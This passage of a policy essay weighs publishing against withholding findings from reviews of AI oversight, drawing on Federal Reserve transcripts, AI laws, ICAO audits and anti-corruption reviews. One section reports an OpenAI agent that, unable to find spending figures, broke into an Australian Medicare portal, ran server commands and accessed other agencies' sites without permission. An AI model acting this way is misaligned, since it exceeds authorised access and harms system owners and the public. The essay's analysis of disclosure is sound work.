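The research also does not support keeping whole reports secret. In Carnegie and Carson's account, the organisation protects the evidence so that it can publish a credible conclusion.

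### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best evidence on how publication affects the way reviewers write and argue comes from the US central bank. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one time, and meets eight times a year to set interest rates. The members knew that staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help with the minutes, but most thought no verbatim record survived. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, they learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along.

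Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned Congress that publishing meeting transcripts would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Federal Reserve nevertheless released the old transcripts and later agreed to publish all future ones after five years. Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said when they knew the public would eventually read them.

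In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) found that members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee formally dissented in 7.5% of public votes but disagreed in about 30% of internal discussions of short-term interest rates. Meade cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where judges dissented in 9% of official decisions but 40% of private votes. A peer review that a committee adopts by consensus may hide as much disagreement, whether or not it is published.

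Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, examined whether publication changed the discussion itself. They coded whether each participant voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed interest rate at meetings from 1989 to 1997. After 1993 participants were less likely to disagree aloud, even after allowing for economic conditions and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. As a check, they looked at formal votes, which the Federal Reserve had always published, and found no change. Participants also became less likely to argue against the proposal and then vote for it.

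This is fairly good evidence that publication made members more cautious, but the economy also changed between the two periods, and new members with academic backgrounds joined the committee. To address this, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared members who had more reason to worry about their reputations with members who had less. Someone new to the Federal Reserve has more to prove than someone who has worked there for 20 years, so publication should affect the newcomer more. Comparing the two removes the effect of changes common to everyone, such as a recession.

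They used software to sort the words of the transcripts into topics and measured two effects that theory predicts. People prepare better because outsiders will judge them, which is the *discipline* effect, and they avoid standing out, which is the *conformity* effect. The table gives their results for the discussion of interest rate policy, as percentages of the average before publication. The right-hand column shows how a newcomer's response differed from that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience.

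| | Average change for all members | Newcomer's change relative to a veteran's |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +30% | +17% (not significant) |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +45% | +78% |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting | −1% (not significant) | +4% |

Members gave longer speeches with more figures and asked one another fewer questions. The Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections, which could account for some of the apparent drop in statements. But that editing wouldn't explain why newcomers changed more than veterans.

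In the meeting's earlier discussion of the economy, for which members prepare for weeks, newcomers quoted more data and raised a wider range of topics relative to veterans. In the policy discussion, where they had to respond to Greenspan's proposal, they kept to fewer topics and agreed more. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rules had changed in 1990, they found almost no such differences, which suggests that the differences did not just continue an earlier trend.

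The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on style. Hansen and colleagues found no significant change in dissent for the committee as a whole. They also compared newcomers with veterans using Meade and Stasavage's measure of voiced disagreement, and the result pointed towards more conformity but wasn't statistically significant. Their result for newcomers in the table also lost significance when they sorted the transcripts into 70 topics instead of 40.

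Hansen and colleagues then tried to weigh discipline against conformity by measuring influence. They counted a member as influential if other members later took up topics that member had discussed. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including over what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting, where the effect ranged from about 2% to 12% depending on the method. They conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as the loss of open debate, but they don't claim that interest rate decisions improved.

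Members may also have moved their arguments outside the meeting. According to Calomiris (2020), the committee settles potentially embarrassing disagreements there. Governors, who work together in Washington, cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, only four of them after 1993. The transcripts may not have caused this drop, since votes were public throughout. Hansen and colleagues' results grew stronger when they looked only at the presidents of the regional reserve banks, who had fewer chances than governors to meet the chair informally.

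Publication should inhibit peer reviewers less than it inhibits FOMC members, because the Federal Reserve publishes almost every word under the speaker's name, while a review team publishes one report in the name of the whole team. A junior reviewer can challenge the team leader without any outsider finding out. The nearest equivalent to the Federal Reserve's policy would be to publish transcripts of the meetings at which governments debate a draft report, or of the team's interviews with a regulator's staff. The FOMC evidence suggests that this would lead to prepared speeches and fewer questions, even if the transcripts were withheld for five years.

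The discipline effect seems more likely to apply to peer reviews, because reviewers who expect outside experts to check a report have a reason to support each finding with evidence. But FOMC members were debating the economy, which can't choose to withhold information, so the studies provide little evidence about whether a government would show reviewers less. That is the drawback that matters most in the repair model.

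The Bank of England has tried to keep both open debate and careful preparation. According to Hansen and colleagues, its rate-setting committee informally split its meetings, debating freely on the first day and reading from prepared scripts on the second. The Bank later began to publish part of its transcripts after a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, which Schonhardt-Bailey says sought to balance demands for transparency against the need for genuine deliberation. Most peer reviews already have a similar division, since the team argues in private and publishes only what it is willing to defend in writing.

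## What a published review of AI oversight could reveal

In the repair model, every exposed weakness did the same harm, but the real harm depends heavily on the finding. Suppose reviewers make five findings about an invented country with one AI regulator and four large developers. The repair times below are rough guesses.

| Finding | Who could exploit it | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator has too few technical staff | Developers that want to avoid hard questions | A year or more |
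| Ministers can overrule the regulator | Developers with allies in government | As long as it takes to change the law |
| Incident reports wait months to be read | Developers that want to play down an incident | Weeks |
| A named developer protects its model weights poorly | Foreign intelligence services and criminals | Months for basic gaps, years for the hardest |
| Government tests miss a class of dangerous capability | Developers, and people looking for a model with that capability | Months |

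Developers' employees answer the regulator's questions and can tell whether the person asking understands the replies, so developers would probably know about the staff shortage before the reviewers did. Anyone else could estimate the team's size from its budget and job advertisements. A hostile reader would therefore learn little from publication, but if parliament never saw the finding, it would set the next budget without knowing about the shortage. If the report added that only one employee could interpret tests for biological weapons, however, a foreign intelligence service would know whom to target and a developer whom to hire away.

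Ministers' power to overrule the regulator is probably in a statute that anyone can read, but outsiders may not know how often ministers use it. If ministers let a company release a model against the regulator's advice, the company would know, but the public would go on treating the release as an expert decision. This problem could take years to fix, so a rule that withheld every finding until the government had fixed the problem would keep this one secret the longest, even though it is one of the least dangerous to publish.

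The backlog of incident reports is easier to fix, since the regulator could move staff and sort the reports by urgency. Until then, a developer that read the finding might report an embarrassing incident, hoping nobody would open the report before its next model came out. But companies that have reported something and heard nothing back may already suspect a backlog. Withholding the finding would mostly hurt organisations exposed to a fault that had been reported, because they would wrongly assume that someone was checking the reports and would warn them.

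Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal or misuse them. Capable attackers therefore know the general methods but not which one would work at a particular company, and a detailed finding would save them from having to find out. The public needs to know whether the regulator had noticed the weakness and could order the company to fix it, but doesn't need the technical details. Reviewers could publish a more general finding, such as that the regulator does not check how developers protect their weights.

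The gap in the government's tests is the hardest of the five to handle. The developers may have noticed it, since they see which tests the government runs on their models. Someone who wanted help with a weapon probably hasn't, and the published finding would show them which capability nobody had checked for in the approved models. The regulator would have to write a new test, perhaps with specialists who have security clearance, then retest models already in use. But if the reviewers published nothing, people would keep relying on approvals that meant less than they seemed to. A statement that the tests omit at least one serious risk, without naming it, would reveal less and make it harder for a minister to present a pass as proof of safety.

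### Security, trade secrets and embarrassment

Governments and companies might keep such findings secret to protect national security, to protect trade secrets, or to avoid embarrassment. National security is a good reason if publication would help someone cause harm that would otherwise be impossible or much harder for them to cause. Trade secrecy protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and EU law also requires the owner to have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

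In the example, the findings about weights and tests raise security concerns. The finding about weights might also reveal trade secrets if it described how the company's computing systems worked. But competitors would gain nothing to copy from learning only that a company guards its weights badly, so a company that called this a trade secret would mostly be protecting its reputation. Governments would want to withhold the other three findings mainly to avoid embarrassment.

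A government can easily cite national security to withhold a finding that is merely embarrassing, because almost any weakness in a regulator has some connection to security. A minister could argue with some plausibility that hostile states would exploit a staff shortage. The officials who decide what is secret may also work for the ministry that the finding criticises. Outsiders can't check the decision without seeing the material, which the officials can withhold on the same grounds.

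An American court case shows how long such a claim can go unchecked. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued for the accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would endanger national security, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. The Air Force declassified the report decades later, and a daughter of one of the engineers found that it said little about the secret equipment but described failures in the plane's maintenance. The families sued again, alleging fraud. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might have been worried about revealing details of the aircraft itself. Even with the full report public, people could still disagree about why the Air Force had withheld it.

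The US executive order of 2009 on classified information forbids officials to classify information to conceal inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. But a ban on a motive is hard to enforce, and asking what publishing a finding would let a particular adversary do that it can't do now is easier. If a ministry still objected to publication after the reviewers had removed every technical detail, security would probably not be its main concern.

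Officials can also argue that harmless facts become dangerous when someone combines them, an argument lawyers call the mosaic theory. Suppose the review said that three of the country's four large developers protected their weights adequately, without naming them. If three companies then advertised that they had passed, readers could identify the fourth. A regulator's public documents might also expose a gap in its tests. Its staff page could list each evaluator's specialty, its contracts could show which laboratories it paid, and its press releases could show that it had tested a model in nine days. Someone who put these together might work out that nobody had tested for biological risks.

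The mosaic theory can justify almost unlimited secrecy, because officials can say that any fact, combined with others, might reveal something sensitive. But withholding a finding protects very little if outsiders can already work out the weakness from public documents. Reviewers could check this by giving the documents to someone without inside access and seeing what that person concludes. Both reviewers and spies can now use an AI model to do much of this work cheaply.

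### What AI laws publish and keep confidential

Legislators have already decided which information about AI developers should be public. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, but the others in the table apply now.

| Law | Published | Sent to officials only | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary Code of Practice | Summary of training content; some summaries of safety frameworks and model reports | Full safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
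| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models, with redactions | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, with redactions | Incident reports | 72 hours |

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect confidentiality. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* lists the interests they must protect, which include trade secrets and source code, public and national security, legal proceedings, classified information, and the effective conduct of inspections, investigations and audits. A regulator's reputation is not on the list, but a regulator could use the ground covering inspections, investigations and audits to withhold the finding about its tests. It might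 also try to stretch that ground to cover the backlog, by arguing that developers would report less carefully if they knew about it.

The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the aim of these rules as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities, which is close to the argument for candor in peer review. The Act makes an exception for disclosures that EU trade secrets law permits, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. It also allows authorities to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement. A review team with members from other continents would probably need such an arrangement to read developers' files.

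Some of the most sensitive uses of AI fall outside the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the Act with the amendments of July 2026, shows that it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A review that took the Act as its standard would therefore not examine how a government oversees those systems, and would have no findings about that oversight to publish.

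Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Those that sign the Code of Practice also promise to send the Commission's AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They publish summaries of these only when needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer therefore first decides what the public sees, although the AI Office can compare it with the full version.

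Oxford Law Blogs (2025) defended confidential disclosure to authorities as a way to reconcile oversight with trade secrets, noting that European courts already examine commercially sensitive evidence under restricted access. Confidential disclosure lets a regulator do its job without exposing a company's methods, but if the regulator itself is failing, the public cannot find that out from documents only the regulator has read.

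California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but lets them redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore often see a company's reason for a redaction, and an investigator can later check whether that reason was honest. A rule for peer reviews could require the same of governments.

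Incident reports under California's SB 53 go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents without identifying the companies. The summary would show other developers what tends to go wrong, but the law doesn't require the office to publish how long it took to read the reports.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law does. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and publish annual reports.

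These laws mostly concern information about companies. In the invented review, they would clearly cover the finding about weights and partly cover the one about tests. They cover much less about staffing, ministerial interference or a backlog. EU law comes closest to covering these, because member states must report every two years on whether their AI authorities have enough money and staff. The reports go to the Commission and then to a board of member states, but the Act does not require anyone to publish them.

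The United States has no comparable federal law, but in September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

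Hiring an auditor does not commit a company to publishing the findings. Unless the January standards require publication, each company will probably decide for itself, as a state does under publication by consent. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Some auditors want stricter terms. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai asked who would audit the auditors and argued that the Accord contained a large loophole. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, called for rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors have a commercial interest, since firms like theirs would sell the audits. But the concern is reasonable, and it matters for peer review too. A government regulator that relies on poor audits will be badly informed,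 and reviewers would need to see the audits to notice the problem.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the model internally, without the safeguards of its public products. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, the agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When it couldn't find the figures, it got into the server and ran commands on it. OpenAI later said that its models had accessed the websites of three other Australian agencies without permission and had taken no records about individual patients or crimes.

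The Australian government first heard about the Medicare breach in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency on 10 September | At least 29 days |
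| From the email to the first time staff looked at it | About 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, after its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have handled its response better.

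The case strongly supports telling the affected government promptly. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could not look for the vulnerability until someone told it about the breach, and anyone else who found the vulnerability in the meantime could have used it. After reading the email, staff needed only four days, including a weekend, to confirm the vulnerability. If OpenAI had written within 72 hours of 12 August, the agency would have known about the breach 26 days earlier.

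The facts were still in dispute after the extra month. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but Stanciuc wrote that the model had stolen login credentials. A first report could contain the same kind of error, which the company could correct later.

Much of the delay would have remained even with a reporting deadline, however. Deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't help until someone there notices it. The definition of an incident also matters. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception counts only if a model uses it against its own developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach probably met neither test. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report to California, not to Australia.

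The case for telling the public equally quickly is weaker. If OpenAI had published the details in August, other attackers could have read about the hole before the agency closed it. By the time Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September, the agency had confirmed the problem and begun repairs. The messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. They probably wanted time both to secure the system and to prepare for criticism. Albanese himself said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

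The government's part in the delay became clear only later. OpenAI had sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the news then took more than a week to reach the officials responsible for AI and cybersecurity. This delay resembles the backlog in the invented review, on a much smaller scale. The messages that revealed it became public on 23 November, when a minister tabled them in parliament at the request of a senator, Fatima Payman. By then the agency already knew about the hole OpenAI had warned of, so publication could hardly have helped an attacker. The messages did show that a faster warning from the company would have been partly wasted.

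The government also ordered a rapid review of its own arrangements. Under the *Terms of Reference* issued by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the review was to examine whether laws, governance and information-sharing were adequate for an incident involving AI. In November the government accepted and published all 18 recommendations but did not release the findings or the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The department that led the review was part of the government under review, and Services Australia took part in it, whereas an international peer review would at least have included outsiders.

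Readers can infer some of the findings from the recommendations. One recommendation is that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed times, so the existing duties were presumably inadequate. But the recommendations don't show how badly each agency performed, so parliament can't easily check whether they address the failures. Parts of the report may well have described weak points in government networks. That could justify removing those parts, but it is less clear why it would justify withholding an account of who told whom, much of which parliament has now seen.

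Two of the recommendations could have opposite effects on how candid companies are. One is to protect developers that report incidents and near misses, much as Australia already limits how the government may use what companies tell it about cyberattacks. The other is for officials to consider making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. A company that feared prosecution would have a reason to reveal less, or to have lawyers check what it says first. Mandatory reporting could offset this, but only for incidents that outsiders could eventually discover. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and to create an AI regulator, so these choices are still open.

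### Publication in proposals for international oversight

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries, rather than companies, by checking whether their oversight of AI met agreed standards. Other countries could refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to them. The proposal borrows from the FATF and the international bodies for aviation and shipping.

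Customs officials and companies would have to know which countries were certified, so this system would require publishing the results, but not the reasons for them. American aviation regulators already do something similar when they publish whether another country's aviation authority meets international standards but not the detailed assessment. If the invented country were publicly refused certification, everyone would know that its oversight had failed, but parliament would not learn whether to hire more staff or stop ministers from interfering. The country would also have a strong reason to bargain over the result, as countries near the FATF's thresholds do.

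A refusal to certify a country could encourage attackers to look for weaknesses there, though it would not show them where to start. If the body also certified countries with minor gaps, readers would learn less from each decision and might trust a certificate too much.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused more on how to check sensitive facts without exposing them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could confirm one another's compliance with an AI agreement without trusting one another. Such methods suit narrow factual questions, such as whether a data centre ran a prohibited training job. Whether ministers pressured a regulator is a matter of judgement, so reviewers would still have to interview people and explain their conclusion.

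Brundage and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outside auditors should have deep, secure access to private information at AI companies. They also set out levels of assurance to indicate how thoroughly an auditor had checked a claim. A peer review could also report levels of assurance. If its public report could not include the evidence, it could still state whether the reviewers had seen test results themselves or relied on what the regulator told them.

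States have so far accepted international reports on AI more readily when the reports are not about a particular country. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI that publishes an annual summary of evidence. The panel covers only non-military uses, and its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The five findings would all fall outside that mandate because each criticizes a particular government.

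Some governments object to outside oversight whether or not its findings are published. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. A voluntary peer review would not give anyone such control, but a certificate backed by trade restrictions might appear to. China has proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation, but it also stresses respect for national sovereignty, a principle that a government could cite to refuse to publish unwelcome findings.

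Developers have objected mainly to the exposure of commercial information. When Google agreed to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, it warned that requirements that exposed trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Their complaints covered far more than publication, and the Code already lets companies remove sensitive commercial information from what they publish. An international peer review would add to developers' concerns, since reviewers from competitors' home countries could see a developer's secrets even if the report left them out.

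## Ways to publish some findings and withhold others

A review body can publish some of the five findings about the invented country and withhold others. Aviation has the clearest example. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for civil flight, audits how well governments oversee the safety of airlines, airports and air traffic control, and publishes each country's scores. It also audits how well governments protect aviation from hijackers and bombers, but shares individual countries' results only with governments.

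### Aviation's public and confidential audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) kept its safety audits confidential at first. In 1995 some states worried that ICAO had no way of checking whether governments supervised their airlines, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. ICAO then assessed 67 states that volunteered over two years, and gave each state's results only to that state. When audits became mandatory in 1999, all member governments could read a summary. In 2004 ICAO extended the audits to more of its safety standards and let other governments read the full reports.

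Opening the results to the public was harder. At a conference in Montreal in March 2006, six African states, Panama and Cuba argued that governments should share the results only with one another, because publication could hurt their airlines or tourism (FlightGlobal). Others had strong reservations because they feared the public would misread the audits (AeroSafety World, 2007). The president of ICAO's Council, Assad Kotaite, offered states two years to improve their oversight before publication. Within half an hour, states that had opposed publication supported it, and many asked for help paying for the improvements. The World Bank and the European Commission replied that only states that agreed to disclosure would get support.

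About 70 states had authorised publication by the end of the conference. ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency* (2006) set a deadline of 23 March 2008 and said that states that missed it would be publicly listed.

By mid-2008 every member state had consented to publication, but each could choose between a full report and a one-page chart. The chart rated eight parts of the oversight system from 1 to 10, while the full reports averaged 152 pages and showed what the auditors had found and whether the government accepted it. Of the 76 states whose choice was known, 61 had chosen the chart (AeroSafety World, 2008). They included Australia, France and the United Kingdom, which had all released a fuller report in the previous round. A rule that lets the reviewed state choose the level of detail can therefore win every state's consent but leave the public with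 very little information.

States with poor results did not always choose the chart. Indonesia posted all 272 pages of its report, even though the auditors found 45% of the requirements not effectively implemented, compared with an average of 40% for the states audited by then.

States no longer decide case by case whether ICAO publishes their audit results, because they accept publication when they sign the agreement that governs the audits. A country's score is the percentage of applicable audit questions that it answers satisfactorily, and anyone can compare countries in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*. ICAO also publicly identifies states with an unresolved *significant safety concern*. It defines this as a government letting an airline or other approved organisation keep operating without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate safety risk. Only governments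 receive the technical details.

ICAO's security audits began in 2002. ICAO shares each full report only with the audited state because a published gap could help someone plan an attack. In 2007 its member states asked for a limited exception so that governments would know about unresolved dangers in other countries. Other governments now see two charts for each audited state, one on its oversight system and one on its compliance with the security standards.

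ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* sets out a separate, much faster procedure for immediate security risks. ICAO sends the government written details within 15 days of the debriefing that ends the audit. The government then has at most 15 more days to deal with the problem. If it fails, ICAO tells all member states that a concern exists but not what it is.

The table compares the two programmes, using figures for 2022 to 2024 from ICAO (2025).

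| | Safety audits | Security audits |
|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Scores by country, and which states have serious unresolved concerns | Worldwide averages and common failings |
| What other governments see | All results, with technical details | Two charts, and which states have serious unresolved concerns |
| Serious concerns open at the end of 2024 | 9, in six named states | 24, in 11 states not named publicly |
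| Audits and other activities carried out | 97 | 114 |
| Activities postponed at a state's request | 10 | 34 |

Governments postponed far more of the security activities than the safety ones, which suggests that publication isn't the main reason they avoid reviewers. The two programmes differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that publication is harmless, but governments clearly may postpone a review even when its findings are confidential.

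ICAO can also respond when a state puts off a safety audit. An advisory group recommended that ICAO consider sending such a state a mandatory request for information and then, if appropriate, declaring a significant safety concern. ICAO reports that its latest manual covers this. A government that avoided an audit could therefore still face a public warning.

ICAO's security programme suggests that the threat of telling other governments can be enough to get a state to fix a problem quickly. States dealt with 17 preliminary concerns before ICAO posted them on its restricted website. But a concern that a state can fix in two weeks is probably a lapse at an airport, such as poor screening of bags, and few of a regulator's failings are that simple to fix.

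ICAO says the openness of its safety audits was instrumental in making flying the safest form of transport. It cites the fall in fatal accidents after 1999, even as traffic grew. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also changed in those years, so it's unclear from the trend how much publication contributed. ICAO's member states nevertheless seem satisfied. At their 2025 assembly, they told ICAO to keep sharing significant safety concerns with the public so that people could make "an informed decision about the safety of air transportation" (Peytchev and Shin, 2025, *USOAP Insight*).

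Dividing findings by subject hides some harmless ones. In the safety programme, more than 45% of states could not show that their authorities could recruit and keep enough qualified staff. In the security programme, 39% of audited states lacked qualified inspectors with sufficient legal powers. A country's shortage of safety inspectors lowers its public score, but a similar shortage of security inspectors stays confidential, even though hijackers would learn little from it.

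States can also publicise their confidential results when these are good. Oman's Civil Aviation Authority announced its strong result in aviation security four months after the auditors' visit (*Oman Records Strong Performance in Aviation Security Compliance*, 2025). A government with a poor result has no reason to do the same, so what the public hears about individual countries is probably too favourable.

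### A public summary of a confidential report

Under the UN Convention against Corruption, two other governments, chosen by lot, review each state that has joined. They write a full report of 80 to 300 pages and a summary of 7 to 12 pages, according to *Implementation Review Mechanism (IRM)*, a guide by the UNCAC Coalition, a network of civil society groups. Under the terms in *Resolutions and Decisions* (2009), issued by UNODC, the UN office that runs the reviews, the UN publishes the summary but keeps the full report confidential unless the reviewed state exercises its "sovereign right to publish" all or part of it. Other governments can ask for the full text, and the reviewed state should try to provide it.

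The reviewed state must agree to both texts before they are final, whereas at the FATF the assessors' wording usually stands when the state disagrees. The rules also call for a "non-adversarial" process and forbid ranking countries, so readers of the summary have no rating to compare with its diplomatic wording.

The UNCAC Coalition's *Meaningful, transparent and inclusive UNCAC implementation reviews* (2025) reports 77 completed reviews in the current cycle. States had published the full report for 48 of them (62%), well below the share of reports that the IMF publishes under its presumption of publication. The IMF has a different membership and can also use its loans to encourage publication, so the wording of the rule probably explains only part of the gap.

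States released far fewer self-assessments, only 13 of the 77. They may be more willing to publish other people's criticism than their own admissions. A self-assessment is also the oldest document in the process, and some governments said they didn't want to publish either text because it would give an outdated picture.

The objection that a report is too old to release is often reasonable, because the reviews take so long. Under the rules, a review should take about six months, but the average completed review took 5.3 years, and those of Bolivia and Honduras took nine. Another 102 reviews were still under way in late 2025, and the network could not establish the status of 13 more. A government that dislikes its draft can delay agreeing to it and later argue that the report is out of date. Outsiders find this hard to challenge if they don't know when the review was supposed to happen. This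 is one reason for the UN to display its review calendar more prominently, as CMI's *Including civil society perspectives in UNCAC* recommends.

More than 60 governments have joined a British initiative whose members commit to publishing their reports, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. The civil society network has its own pledge, which also covers timetables and consultation. By November 2025, 42 states had signed it, but only Chile, North Macedonia, Switzerland and the United States fully complied. Governments can easily break these promises because they still have to release each document themselves.

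The convention's members adopted a resolution on the next phase of reviews at a conference in Doha in 2025 (UNIS Vienna (2025)). UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 resolution on the next phase of the IRM* notes that the resolution encourages states to publish their reports but does not require them to. The new reviews start in 2027, and states may then choose to publish reports on their progress afterwards (UNCAC Coalition (2026)).

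A review of AI oversight with a public summary would have a similar weakness. The full report might say that only one employee could interpret tests for biological weapons and that ministers had twice overruled the regulator. A summary that needed the government's approval might say that the regulator could benefit from more technical capacity and clearer decision procedures. That would be true but too vague to be of much use to a member of parliament.

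### Confidentiality that a government can lose

The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee (CPT) visits prisons, police stations and psychiatric hospitals without needing an invitation. Its reports stay confidential unless the government asks for them to be published. But if a government fails to co-operate or refuses to improve conditions, the committee can make a public statement. The government must first have a chance to explain itself, and two thirds of the committee's members must agree.

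The committee made such statements only about ten times between 1992 and 2024. The first concerned Turkey, which had not allowed the committee's reports on it to be published. The committee described torture equipment it had found in police buildings in Ankara and Diyarbakır, so the government lost much of the protection that confidentiality had given it.

The committee cannot speak out merely because a government refuses publication. A government that lets the committee in, answers its letters and makes some improvements can keep the committee's reports secret indefinitely. This gives the government a reason to co-operate, but the public may never learn what the committee found.

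The threat also works less well on a government that doesn't mind the publicity. Russia kept most of its reports secret despite four public statements about Chechnya and the surrounding region. Belgium was more responsive. In 2017 the committee publicly criticised it for failing to guarantee basic services to prisoners during guards' strikes, and in 2019 Belgium passed a law guaranteeing those services. Prisoners had also put pressure on the state by taking it to court.

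Governments can agree in advance to automatic publication of the committee's future reports, as Finland, Sweden, Moldova, Ukraine and others have done. The committee then releases each report. Officials who dislike the findings can't block publication by doing nothing, as they can under the anti-corruption pledges. They would have to withdraw their government's consent, which outsiders would notice.

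GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, also needs a state's agreement to publish its evaluation. Nearly all members give it, but Belarus refused for years and carried out few of the group's recommendations. In March 2019, seven years after adopting its first report on the country, GRECO publicly declared Belarus non-compliant and explained its main concerns. It had never taken this step before. Outsiders then knew the verdict and the main reasons for it, but they still couldn't read the full evaluation.

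A body that reviewed AI regulators could credibly make this threat about only some of its findings. Publishing evidence of torture doesn't help torturers, so the anti-torture committee can carry out its threat without putting prisoners at greater risk. If a government stopped answering an AI review body's letters and the body responded by publishing how a developer's weights could be stolen, the publication would harm the developer and the public. The government would know this and could reasonably expect the body not to publish. A finding that ministers had interfered would suit the threat better, since the body could publish it without helping an attacker.

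### A delay for repairs

Under *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, a researcher who finds a software flaw that criminals could use tells the company that makes the software, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes the details. If the company misses the deadline, the researcher may publish anyway, because some companies would never fix the flaw without the prospect of publication.

The usual deadlines are short. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates such reports, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has traditionally allowed 90. If the company issues a patch in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team allows only seven days.

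In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces each discovery within about a week. It gives the company, product and deadline but no technical details, so others know that a fix should be coming. The announcement resembles ICAO's notice of a security concern, which goes only to governments, but it is public and therefore also reaches people who might start looking for the flaw.

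A government can't fix a regulator in 90 days. A software company can write one patch and send it to every customer, whereas a regulator may need a bigger budget or a new law, and then months to recruit and train people. If the law must be changed to stop ministers from overruling the regulator, the ministers who would have to propose the change would lose power.

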